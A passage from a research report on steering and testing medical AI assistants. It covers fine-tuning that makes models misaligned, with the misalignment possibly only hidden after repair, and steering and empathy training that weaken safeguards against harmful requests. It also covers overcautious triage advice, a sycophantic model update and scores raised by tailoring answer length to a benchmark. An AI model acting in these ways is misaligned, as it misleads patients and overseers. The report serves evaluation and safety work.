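The share of bad answers left in the data does not explain these results. The model trained after a quarter of the bad answers were corrected gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained after half were deleted, even though its data had a larger share of bad answers (38 per cent, compared with 33 per cent). Correcting a quarter also raised the quality of answers to new medical questions by 17.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting half raised it by 4.5 points. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them had no clear benefit.

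Correcting a quarter also worked better than deleting it for Gemma 4 12B and for bad financial advice. But each result comes from only three training runs, and Epifano did not test full fine-tuning or larger models.

A developer who discovers the problem after training may be able to repair much of it quickly. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o copy that had learned from insecure code, using about 120 examples of either secure code or correct health advice. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent with secure code and 0.5 per cent with health advice. After longer training, the copy given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy given secure code, so the repair may work better with examples from the original subject.

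Epifano used a longer repair, with 1,712 correct medical answers. This cut misaligned answers from 28.5 to 2.4 per cent, while the same number of ordinary chat examples cut them to 14.9 per cent. Correct answers to medical questions that were not in the original training data worked about as well. But medical answers remained more than 10 points worse than the untrained model's.

The repair may also hide the misalignment without removing it. Epifano cites an earlier study in which models that passed the usual test questions could still become misaligned when a prompt resembled the bad training examples. A medical assistant receives such prompts all day.

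Medical exams are a poor check for this damage. In Epifano's experiments, every model scored within one point of the original model's combined score on each medical exam, but the quality of their written answers differed by more than 50 points. A better test is to have clinicians read free-text answers to new medical questions, and to include some unrelated questions to check for misalignment. If the developer can't have every training answer checked, a model judge can help choose which ones to correct first. Correcting the quarter that a judge rated most harmful reduced misalignment by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter.

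### Empathy training and safeguards

Training can also make a model comply with more harmful requests. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion weights on a standard collection of empathetic conversations. This weakened the safeguards of three of them. Qwen2.5 7B went from complying with 40 per cent of the harmful requests in one test to 75 per cent.

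A different collection with more disagreeable users lowered the figure to 36 per cent. Cheung and Yang then rewrote ordinary conversations so that difficult users received warm replies that calmed the situation without giving in. Training on these conversations reduced compliance with harmful requests in all four models and kept the tone warm, so empathy training does not have to weaken safeguards. General knowledge scores fell slightly.

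Ibrahim and colleagues found no such weakening in their warm models, but they used a different set of harmful requests. One of Cheung and Yang's two measures also counted as harmful any reply that lacked the usual wording of a refusal, which could exaggerate the problem.

### Steering vectors and refusals

Steering vectors can weaken safeguards without any training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Depending on the target behaviour, steering raised the success rate of simple attempts to get round safeguards by up to 57 per cent or lowered it by up to 50 per cent. Steering a Qwen model toward "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4 to 42 per cent.

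The two-number activations from the earlier examples show one way this could happen. Suppose a higher first number makes the model more likely to refuse. Adding half of the plain-wording vector, (−2, 2), lowers that number by 1, so the model writes more plainly but also refuses less. Using (0, 2) instead would leave the first number unchanged at that layer. However, Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the overlap between vectors did not stop one behaviour from affecting another. They also note disagreement about whether overlap with safety directions predicts these effects.

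A vector can also make a model refuse more. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested applying a vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from picking up an unwanted trait. Using this method against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points in all three models, far more than it reduced hallucination. Using it against sycophancy had small effects that differed between models and safety tests. General knowledge and coherence barely changed in either case. Because a model that refuses more might also refuse legitimate questions, the medical developer would have to check that the assistant still answers a parent whose child has swallowed tablets.

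Yang and colleagues found that weaker steering usually reduces the intended effect along with the side effects, so researchers are also developing more selective methods. *STR* (2026) describes OPIUM, a method designed to keep the intended change while suppressing harmful side effects.

### Open and commercial models

Most of the evidence on steering vectors comes from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's experiments show that changing internal features can also make a large commercial model misaligned, but outside developers are more likely to cause side effects in such models through prompts or fine-tuning.

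The fine-tuning results for commercial models come from GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too agreeable, so changes in manner can also cause problems in a released product. Casino and colleagues tested newer commercial models, but only with prompts and without checking the medical advice. A developer fine-tuning a current model can't assume that it will lose the 8.6 points on medical questions that the older models lost on average, or that it will lose none. To measure any loss, the developer can train a neutral copy alongside the warm one and give both the same medical cases, including some from frightened users and some from users who have already settled on the wrong diagnosis.

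## Tests of medical answers without real patients

Developers can test a model's medical answers before any patient sees them by giving it written cases. Physicians score the replies, or a model judge scores them using physicians' criteria. The tests can include as many emergencies as the developers want and repeat each case with small changes, so they can measure what the model knows, how consistent it is and how much its advice depends on wording. But researchers write the patient's words, so the tests don't measure how people describe their own symptoms or whether they follow the advice.

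### Scoring an answer with a rubric

OpenAI released HealthBench, a large test of this kind, in May 2025. Warner and colleagues report that it contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. Language models generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. The model being tested writes the next reply, and a judge model scores it against some of the 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese.

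Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. Suppose a user writes that her father's speech is suddenly slurred and one of his arms is weak.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes |
| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No |
| Suggests giving him aspirin while they wait | −8 | Yes |

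The score is the answer's points divided by the total positive points available, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. Here it is (10 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 2/15, or 0.13. Without the advice about aspirin, which could worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, the answer would have scored 0.67. HealthBench averages the scores over all conversations, weighting each equally however many criteria it has.

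Under this rule, an answer can score well despite a dangerous omission. If a rubric gives 10 points for calling an ambulance and 20 for other things, an answer that gets everything right except the ambulance also scores 0.67. The medical developer should therefore report the emergency criteria separately. One part of HealthBench comes close to this, using 3,671 of the conversations and only 34 criteria for critical behaviours such as referring emergencies, each validated by several physicians.

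Scores on the full test rose quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0 out of 100 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning. But *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance dropped by a third in the worst case and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing details.

### Errors by the judge and in the rubric

A HealthBench score depends on how accurately the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians make 29,511 of these decisions, with at least two physicians on each. Macro F1 measures agreement from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to "met" and "not met". OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got almost the same result on a sample. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.698, while the physicians scored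 0.672 against each other.

The judges therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. The check covered only the 34 shared criteria, so it gives little evidence about agreement on the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

The rubric can also cause scoring errors. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) studied criteria that bundle several requirements into one. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets all 6 points, but it would get only 2 if each sign were a separate criterion worth 2 points. If the single criterion instead required all three signs, an answer that mentions two would get no points, whereas it would get 4 with separate criteria.

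Dixit and Hosseini split the bundled criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark described below, and had the same judges score the same answers again. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the model and judge, in conversations with an "at least one" criterion, and rose by about 19 points in those with an "all of" criterion. These changes partly cancelled out over the whole benchmark, so average scores for six models fell by at most 2.9 points, and their ranking did not change.

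A developer can therefore use such a benchmark to compare two versions of an assistant, but a fixed pass mark, such as 60, would be hard to justify. Splitting can also be wrong. If any one of three warnings would keep the patient safe, the physician may have meant "at least one".

Missing criteria may be a bigger problem. In 89 per cent of the conversations, at least three of five judge models classified the rubric as missing something the request called for. This figure is rough, because the models' verdicts on which criteria were faulty often differed, and nobody has yet compared them with clinicians' verdicts.

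### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models' answers to clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with its own rubric. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the cases cover consultations, medical writing and research. About a third come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

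| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Because the benchmark favours hard cases, a score of 48.1 does not mean that the model fails half the time in ordinary use. The comparison with physicians may also be unfair to the models, since some of the cases came from attempts to make models fail.

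The scoring may be unfair to the physicians, who had unlimited time and web access but may still have written less. A rubric gives points for each item an answer mentions, so a short, correct answer can lose points. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions in several steps. Its answers of under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. The comparison with physicians is good evidence that the models' answers contained more of what physicians wanted to see, but weaker evidence that a clinician would do better to follow them.

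OpenAI tried to offset the advantage of long answers with a penalty. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

where s is the original score from 0 to 1, ℓ is the answer's length in characters and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 5,000 characters loses 0.088, or 8.8 points out of 100. One of 2,000 characters loses nothing, and a shorter one gains a little.

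The length penalty can change which model scores higher. The KMed report gives scores for two newer models with extended reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 5 scored 67.9 before the penalty and 57.8 after it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 after the penalty. Its answers averaged about 3,100 characters, so it must have scored about 62 before.

A developer can also raise a score by tailoring answers to the scoring formula. The MDIA team told its system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. That cut alone adds 4.7 points to the score if the content stays the same. Busy clinicians may well prefer the shorter answers, but the gain doesn't show that the medical content improved.

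### What the clinical product added

ChatGPT for Clinicians raised GPT-5.4's score by 10.9 points. This is unusually direct evidence about domain steering because the underlying model stayed the same, whereas most of the comparisons of medical and general models described earlier changed the model as well. The gain was also much larger than the 1.9-point improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

But the product, unlike the plain model, can search millions of peer-reviewed sources and cite them, and it has reusable workflows for tasks such as referral letters. Its instructions may also set a length or style that suits the rubric. The Decoder points out that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way the benchmark works. OpenAI built both the product and the benchmark, so its staff probably had the same idea of a good answer for each.

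OpenAI could separate these causes by testing the plain model with only the search added, then with only the instructions added, and by having outside physicians write new cases. Until someone does this, the result supports only the claim that a product built around a general model can score much higher than the model alone on the tasks its developer had in mind. It doesn't show that the product would help the public, who ask different questions and can't easily spot a mistake.

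Newer general models have since caught up with ChatGPT for Clinicians, the April product. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 to its 59.0, although the two scores come from different teams. The MeditronFO researchers decline to compare their own HealthBench scores with published ones because they used a different judge, and the same caution applies here.

OpenAI also had doctors try the product in their everyday work before its launch. The doctors judged 99.6 per cent of the answers in 6,924 conversations to be safe and accurate. If each conversation had one answer, they found problems with about 28 answers, but the percentage doesn't show how serious those problems were.

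### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

The medical assistant in this report is closer to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 30 clinical scenarios and turned each into two short written cases, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added measurements such as blood results.

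They then varied four details in each of the 60 vignettes. The patient was black or white, and a man or a woman. The patient did or didn't face an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. The message did or didn't include another person's opinion, such as a friend saying "it's nothing serious". This gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each vignette, and 960 answers in total. Because the medical facts stay the same across the 16 versions, a change in the advice must come from the added details or from chance.

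Three physicians had chosen the right level of urgency for each case, and they agreed closely. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, where only one level was right. Undertriage is advice less urgent than the case needs, and overtriage is advice more urgent than it needs.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
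|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health undertriaged the case in 33 of its 64 answers to emergencies, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its answers often described the danger and then gave a reason to discount it. In an asthma case where an inhaler had not worked, the reason was that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

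Other people's opinions swayed the assistant in the borderline cases. When the message included an opinion, 13 per cent of the answers differed from the usual advice for the case, compared with 3 per cent when it did not. Some opinions were falsely reassuring and others falsely alarming, and the answers changed in both directions. Of all 40 changed answers, with or without an opinion, 21 were less urgent. Of the 32 that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted, so in this test the opinions seldom led to clearly unsafe advice.

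Race and sex had no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. For black patients, the results were consistent with anything from 8 points less undertriage to 14 points more.

### Two scenarios behind the headline

The 52 per cent figure comes from only two scenarios, the asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists the errors for each version.

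| Scenario | Undertriage with measurements | Undertriage with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The last row is a separate test of textbook emergencies, and ChatGPT Health caught all of them. If the main figure had included these, undertriage would have been 33 of 192, or 17 per cent. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

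A reviewer also pointed out in the study's *Peer Review File* that the 960 answers were not 960 separate tests, since the changes in race, sex and so on mostly made no difference. Sixteen answers about the same asthma attack show that the error is consistent, but not whether the assistant would also miss a heart attack.

The study still identified a specific weakness that the medical developer can look for. In every missed case, the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop, and the patient did not yet seem desperately ill. New test cases could include early sepsis or a head injury in someone who takes blood thinners.

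### How the answer format changes the result

The researchers also told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI objected that people don't use the product this way, Riddle (2026) reported in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. According to DHInsights, the company says ChatGPT Health works through conversation, with users adding details as it asks for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues respond that their cases were clearer and more complete than most real messages, so real users might get worse advice.

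Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In their first experiment, they wrote a new asthma case and asked the models to answer it in two ways. When the models had to choose a lettered option, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. When they could answer in their own words, both recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts. Two Claude models got the case right either way.

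The second experiment tested six models on the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race and so on, in four formats. A physician checked the versions in everyday language, and two model judges turned the free-text answers into letter choices.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Undertriage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 82% | 17% |
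| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Everyday language | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Everyday language | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

This time, free text produced more undertriage than letters did, but the free-text answers counted as errors were less serious than that suggests. A typical one told the patient with diabetes to be seen today, to check their blood sugar and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't check. The judges had to score the main recommendation, and the four-letter scale has no level for "today", so they put this answer under "24–48 hours".

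Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the original undertriage rate depends on the format. They also question the reference answers, because one physician who reviewed some of the responses did not think emergency care was the only acceptable advice for the asthma case. The three physicians who set the reference answers had relied on published guidelines.

Their results do not clear ChatGPT Health, because they did not test it. According to the original study's records, the product ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model. They point out that ChatGPT Health undertriaged only one of the basic versions of the four emergency vignettes, which leave out the added details. But that figure is partly luck, because the basic version of the symptoms-only asthma case was the only one of its 16 versions that ChatGPT Health got right.

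Whether the conditional advice is safe depends on what the patient does next. A patient who owns a ketone meter and follows every step will reach hospital in time, but one who stops reading at "get seen today" may book an evening appointment. The medical developer could avoid this ambiguity by having the assistant put the emergency instruction first, as in the sample prompt earlier in the report.

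Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the models a longer prompt, with instructions to think like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon it needs care. GPT-5.3 Instant gave an acceptable answer in 90 per cent of the cases, up from 87 per cent with the simple letter format. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent. They ran each model only once with this prompt, so small differences mean little, but the 15-point fall is a good reason to retest a medical prompt whenever the model changes.

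### Missing crisis banners

ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions with measurements and 16 without. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 answers. In one scenario, it always appeared when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

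The study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, told reporters that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds*. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the alerts were inconsistent. The supplement counts the banner in 16 of 96 answers to people who had a method in mind and 23 of 96 answers to people with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 16 came from one scenario, and all 23 from another.

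These figures also cover only the banner, and an answer without one may still urge the person to get help. *Large language models for late-life depression* graded the text of the answers instead. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. The medical developer should test the banner and the text separately, since either could fail while the other works.

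### Twenty-two versions of ChatGPT

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) found no overall improvement across 22 versions, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2. The study used 45 cases based on real people's descriptions of their symptoms in an online community. Each version answered every case ten times, choosing between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care.

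The best version, o1-mini, was right 74 per cent of the time. That is only slightly better than always recommending non-emergency care, which would score 67 per cent because it was the right answer in 30 of the 45 cases.

Most errors were advice to see a doctor when self-care would have been enough. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made 217 errors in 450 answers, 216 of them too cautious, and it almost never recommended self-care. Advice like this rarely misses an emergency, but it gives a worried person little help in deciding whether to see a doctor, and it could fill waiting rooms with people who don't need one.

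These results differ from those of the ChatGPT Health study, in which half the answers about emergencies were not urgent enough, probably because the two studies used different cases. Kopka and colleagues wanted the mix of problems that people actually bring to the internet, so only two of their cases were emergencies. Every version except GPT-5 recognised both every time, and GPT-5 missed an emergency a few times. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who ran the ChatGPT Health study, included emergencies that were easy to underestimate. A developer needs both kinds of test, the first to estimate the burden of needless visits and the second to detect rare dangers.

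Because answers to the same case often varied, Kopka and colleagues took the least urgent of the ten answers as the final one. This raised average accuracy by 4 percentage points. For o4-mini-high, it raised the share of correct self-care advice from 48 to 77 per cent.

They warn against offering this method to the public. If an assistant recognises an emergency in 90 per cent of its answers, and the answers vary independently, all ten will recommend emergency care only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so taking the least urgent answer would miss the emergency the other 65 per cent of the time. The test included only two emergencies, both easy to recognise, so its results barely showed this danger.

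### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the ChatGPT Health study on the product itself, which has since changed. *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a space for sharing medical records, in July 2026. The model behind the free service has also changed. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI had physicians write answers to typical health conversations, and a separate panel compared them with the models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This supports OpenAI's claim of progress, but the company designed and ran the comparison.

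Newer models still miss emergencies in separate tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. These results are better than ChatGPT Health's on asthma, but the cases were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the newer model.

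A developer can't rely on the model to flag its own mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence along with its advice. The chatbots undertriaged emergencies in 23 answers and gave high confidence in all 23, so an alert for low confidence would have caught none of them. The chatbots gave high confidence in 96 per cent of all their answers.

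### Testing a whole conversation

All the triage tests so far scored a single reply. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' second experiment, 37 per cent of the free-text answers included a question for the patient, and 60 per cent gave advice that depended on something the patient had not said. A test that scores only the first reply can't show whether the assistant would have reached the right advice one message later.

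One remedy is to simulate the patient, as *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) did to test two triage tools. For one tool, a language model played the patient and replied in free text. For the other, the simulated patient answered only yes or no, according to the case record. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would prefer fixed scripts with the patient's answers written in advance, so that a second language model can't introduce errors. A script is easier to repeat, but it must include an answer to every question the assistant might ask.

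*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested an assistant in simulated conversations against limits set in advance. At least three physicians rated each case. The assistant undertriaged 28 of 406 urgent cases, or 6.9 per cent, and allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9.8 per cent. That upper figure had to be below 5 per cent to pass, so the assistant failed. It also failed on non-urgent cases, where it undertriaged 18 per cent, but easily met the limit for overtriage.

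This design suits the medical developer better than a single benchmark score because it includes hundreds of urgent cases, treats undertriage and overtriage separately, and prevents the developer from choosing a convenient pass mark afterwards. However, a simulated patient has a complete case record to draw on and will mention the stiff neck if the assistant asks about it. A real person may not think it worth mentioning, or may close the app before the assistant asks.

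## Randomised studies with people seeking health information

Real people forget symptoms, misread answers and ignore good advice, so researchers have also tested chatbots with members of the public. In a randomised study, researchers randomly assign each participant to a version. If the groups are large and their results differ clearly, the cause is probably whatever the researchers changed.

### People with and without a chatbot

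Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written case. The ten cases ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and each person worked through up to two. The cases included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, because real patients also have to work out what matters.

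Participants said which health service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. The five services ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Three doctors had revised each case until they agreed on the right service. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person should consider, and naming at least one of these conditions counted as a correct answer.

One group used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, another used one based on Llama 3, and a third used one based on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each group gave 600 answers. Bean and colleagues also gave the full cases directly to the models.

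| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group would have. The control group was also better at naming the more serious conditions that the doctors had flagged.

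Chatbot users and the control group did not differ reliably in their choice of service. Overall, 43 per cent of choices were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People in every group tended to choose care less urgent than the case required. With 600 answers per group, the study could have missed a difference of about five percentage points.

The choice of service should matter more to the medical developer than the name of the condition, and the models were much weaker at it. On their own, they chose the right service in 56.3 per cent of cases on average, so even people who copied their advice exactly would have chosen the wrong one more than four times out of ten. The gap between people and models is also easier to interpret for the choice of service, because wrong guesses were not penalised when naming conditions. That favours long lists, and participants named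 only 1.33 conditions on average.

### Where the information was lost

Given the full text of a case, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When people used the models, the replies mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, and people included one in their final answers in less than 35%. Some information therefore never reached the models, but even more was lost between the models' replies and people's final answers.

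Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

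The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in the UK. In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

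Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7 per cent were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One person trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms to test it.

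These failures suggest two changes to the medical assistant's prompt. The assistant could be told to ask about the most important missing symptoms before it gives non-urgent advice, as a doctor would, and then to recommend one action instead of leaving the user to choose among several explanations. Bean and colleagues did not test either change.

### Exams and simulated patients

A developer would not have found these problems with standard tests. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions from MedQA, the medical exam benchmark, that covered the same conditions as the cases. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did on the cases when using the models. In several instances, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent on the matching case.

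Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real participants would do. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o in 300 conversations, instructing it to act as a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients chose the right service 57.3 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, well above the rates for real participants.

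The simulated patients also varied much less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on the choice of service, and no higher at naming conditions. This weakens the evidence from the simulated conversations described in the previous section. A simulation in which patients forget symptoms or lose interest might predict real people's results better, but a developer would have to check it against real people first.

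### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. No one seems to have published a repeat with current models. Better models should make fewer outright errors, such as the foreign phone numbers, and may ask better questions. It is less clear that they would stop people from overlooking the right suggestion. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is uncertain whether users would benefit.

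The study also provides little evidence about frightened patients. Its participants received £2.25 to consider someone else's symptoms, so they had less reason to persist than a person in pain. But they also had a written description of the symptoms, which should have made it easier to tell the chatbot everything.

### Changing only the system prompt

Bean and colleagues tested whole models, so their study can't show what steering contributes. A trial by Google researchers, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to showing this. It gave US adults a chatbot in the Google Health app to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. The versions of the chatbot differed only in their system prompt, and all used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same screens.

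The control prompt told the model to respond as it normally would, stay on health topics, give no medical advice and keep a running summary with headings such as "Questions to Ask Your Doctor". The structured prompt added a ten-step plan. The chatbot asked about the visit and the patient's concerns, explained what the doctor might do, reviewed medicines and history, and picked out the three most important questions to raise. It also covered alternatives to treatment and what to do if a treatment didn't work.

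The structured prompt had two versions. The standard one told the chatbot to ask one question at a time, and the concise one was meant to keep replies under 70 words. Their results did not differ reliably, so Tan and colleagues combined them.

Patients rated the experience straight afterwards. Three primary care doctors, who didn't know which prompt had been used, rated a sample of the completed conversations. The table shows the share of conversations rated 4 or 5 out of 5. On the doctors' measures, a conversation counted only if every relevant step was rated 4 or 5.

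| Measure | Control prompt | Structured prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors: comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Doctors: suited to the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Doctors: medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Doctors: appropriate | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Patients: felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients: knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patients: satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
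| Patients: would use it again | 65.8% | 76.6% |

This is good evidence that instructions alone can change how useful a chatbot seems to patients and doctors. The control was fairly demanding, because its prompt already asked for a list of questions. Doctors rated the lists as comprehensive about equally often in both groups (88.5 and 89.0 per cent), though the structured prompts made the questions fit the patient better. The overall gain in comprehensiveness came from the other steps.

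The trial does not show which instruction helped. The structured prompts also included instructions to use a compassionate tone, explain medical terms and take more initiative, so the ten-step plan may account for only part of the improvement. A developer who copied only the plan might get a smaller benefit.

Safety ratings were slightly lower with the structured prompts, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The doctors rated only 83 control conversations and 189 structured ones, too few to rule out a drop of several points. They judged about five conversations highly useful but not fully reliable, all from the concise version. That is too few to conclude that the shorter replies were the cause, but a developer who shortens an assistant's answers should check whether any warnings have been lost.

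The chatbot was weakest at gathering information about the patient. Doctors rated its questions as sufficiently complete in 74.6 per cent of conversations with the structured prompts and 63.9 per cent with the control prompt. The chatbot needed only enough detail to prepare someone for an appointment, and an assistant that decides whether the person needs an appointment would have to ask more.

### From 5,960 people to 802

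Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people but analysed only 802. The table shows where the others went.

| Stage | Control prompt | Structured prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People randomised | not reported | not reported | 5,960 |
| People who started a conversation | 321 | 1,335 | 1,656 |
| Conversations they started | 378 | 1,579 | 1,957 |
| Removed: empty or not about health | 173 | 662 | 835 |
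| Removed: entered by another route | 58 | 145 | 203 |
| Removed: person not eligible | 6 | 47 | 53 |
| Conversations analysed | 141 | 725 | 866 |
| People analysed | 135 | 667 | 802 |

The study deliberately assigned four in five people to a structured prompt. Most of the missing participants never started a conversation, so they had not seen how their chatbot behaved and their absence is unlikely to favour either prompt. It does mean that the results apply to people keen enough to try the tool.

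The later exclusions are more concerning because the prompt could have influenced them. The structured prompts told the chatbot to open by asking what kind of doctor the person would see. Someone who would have answered that question might have written nothing when given the control prompt, and so been excluded from the analysis. Tan and colleagues kept 46 per cent of the conversations with structured prompts and 37 per cent of those with the control prompt.

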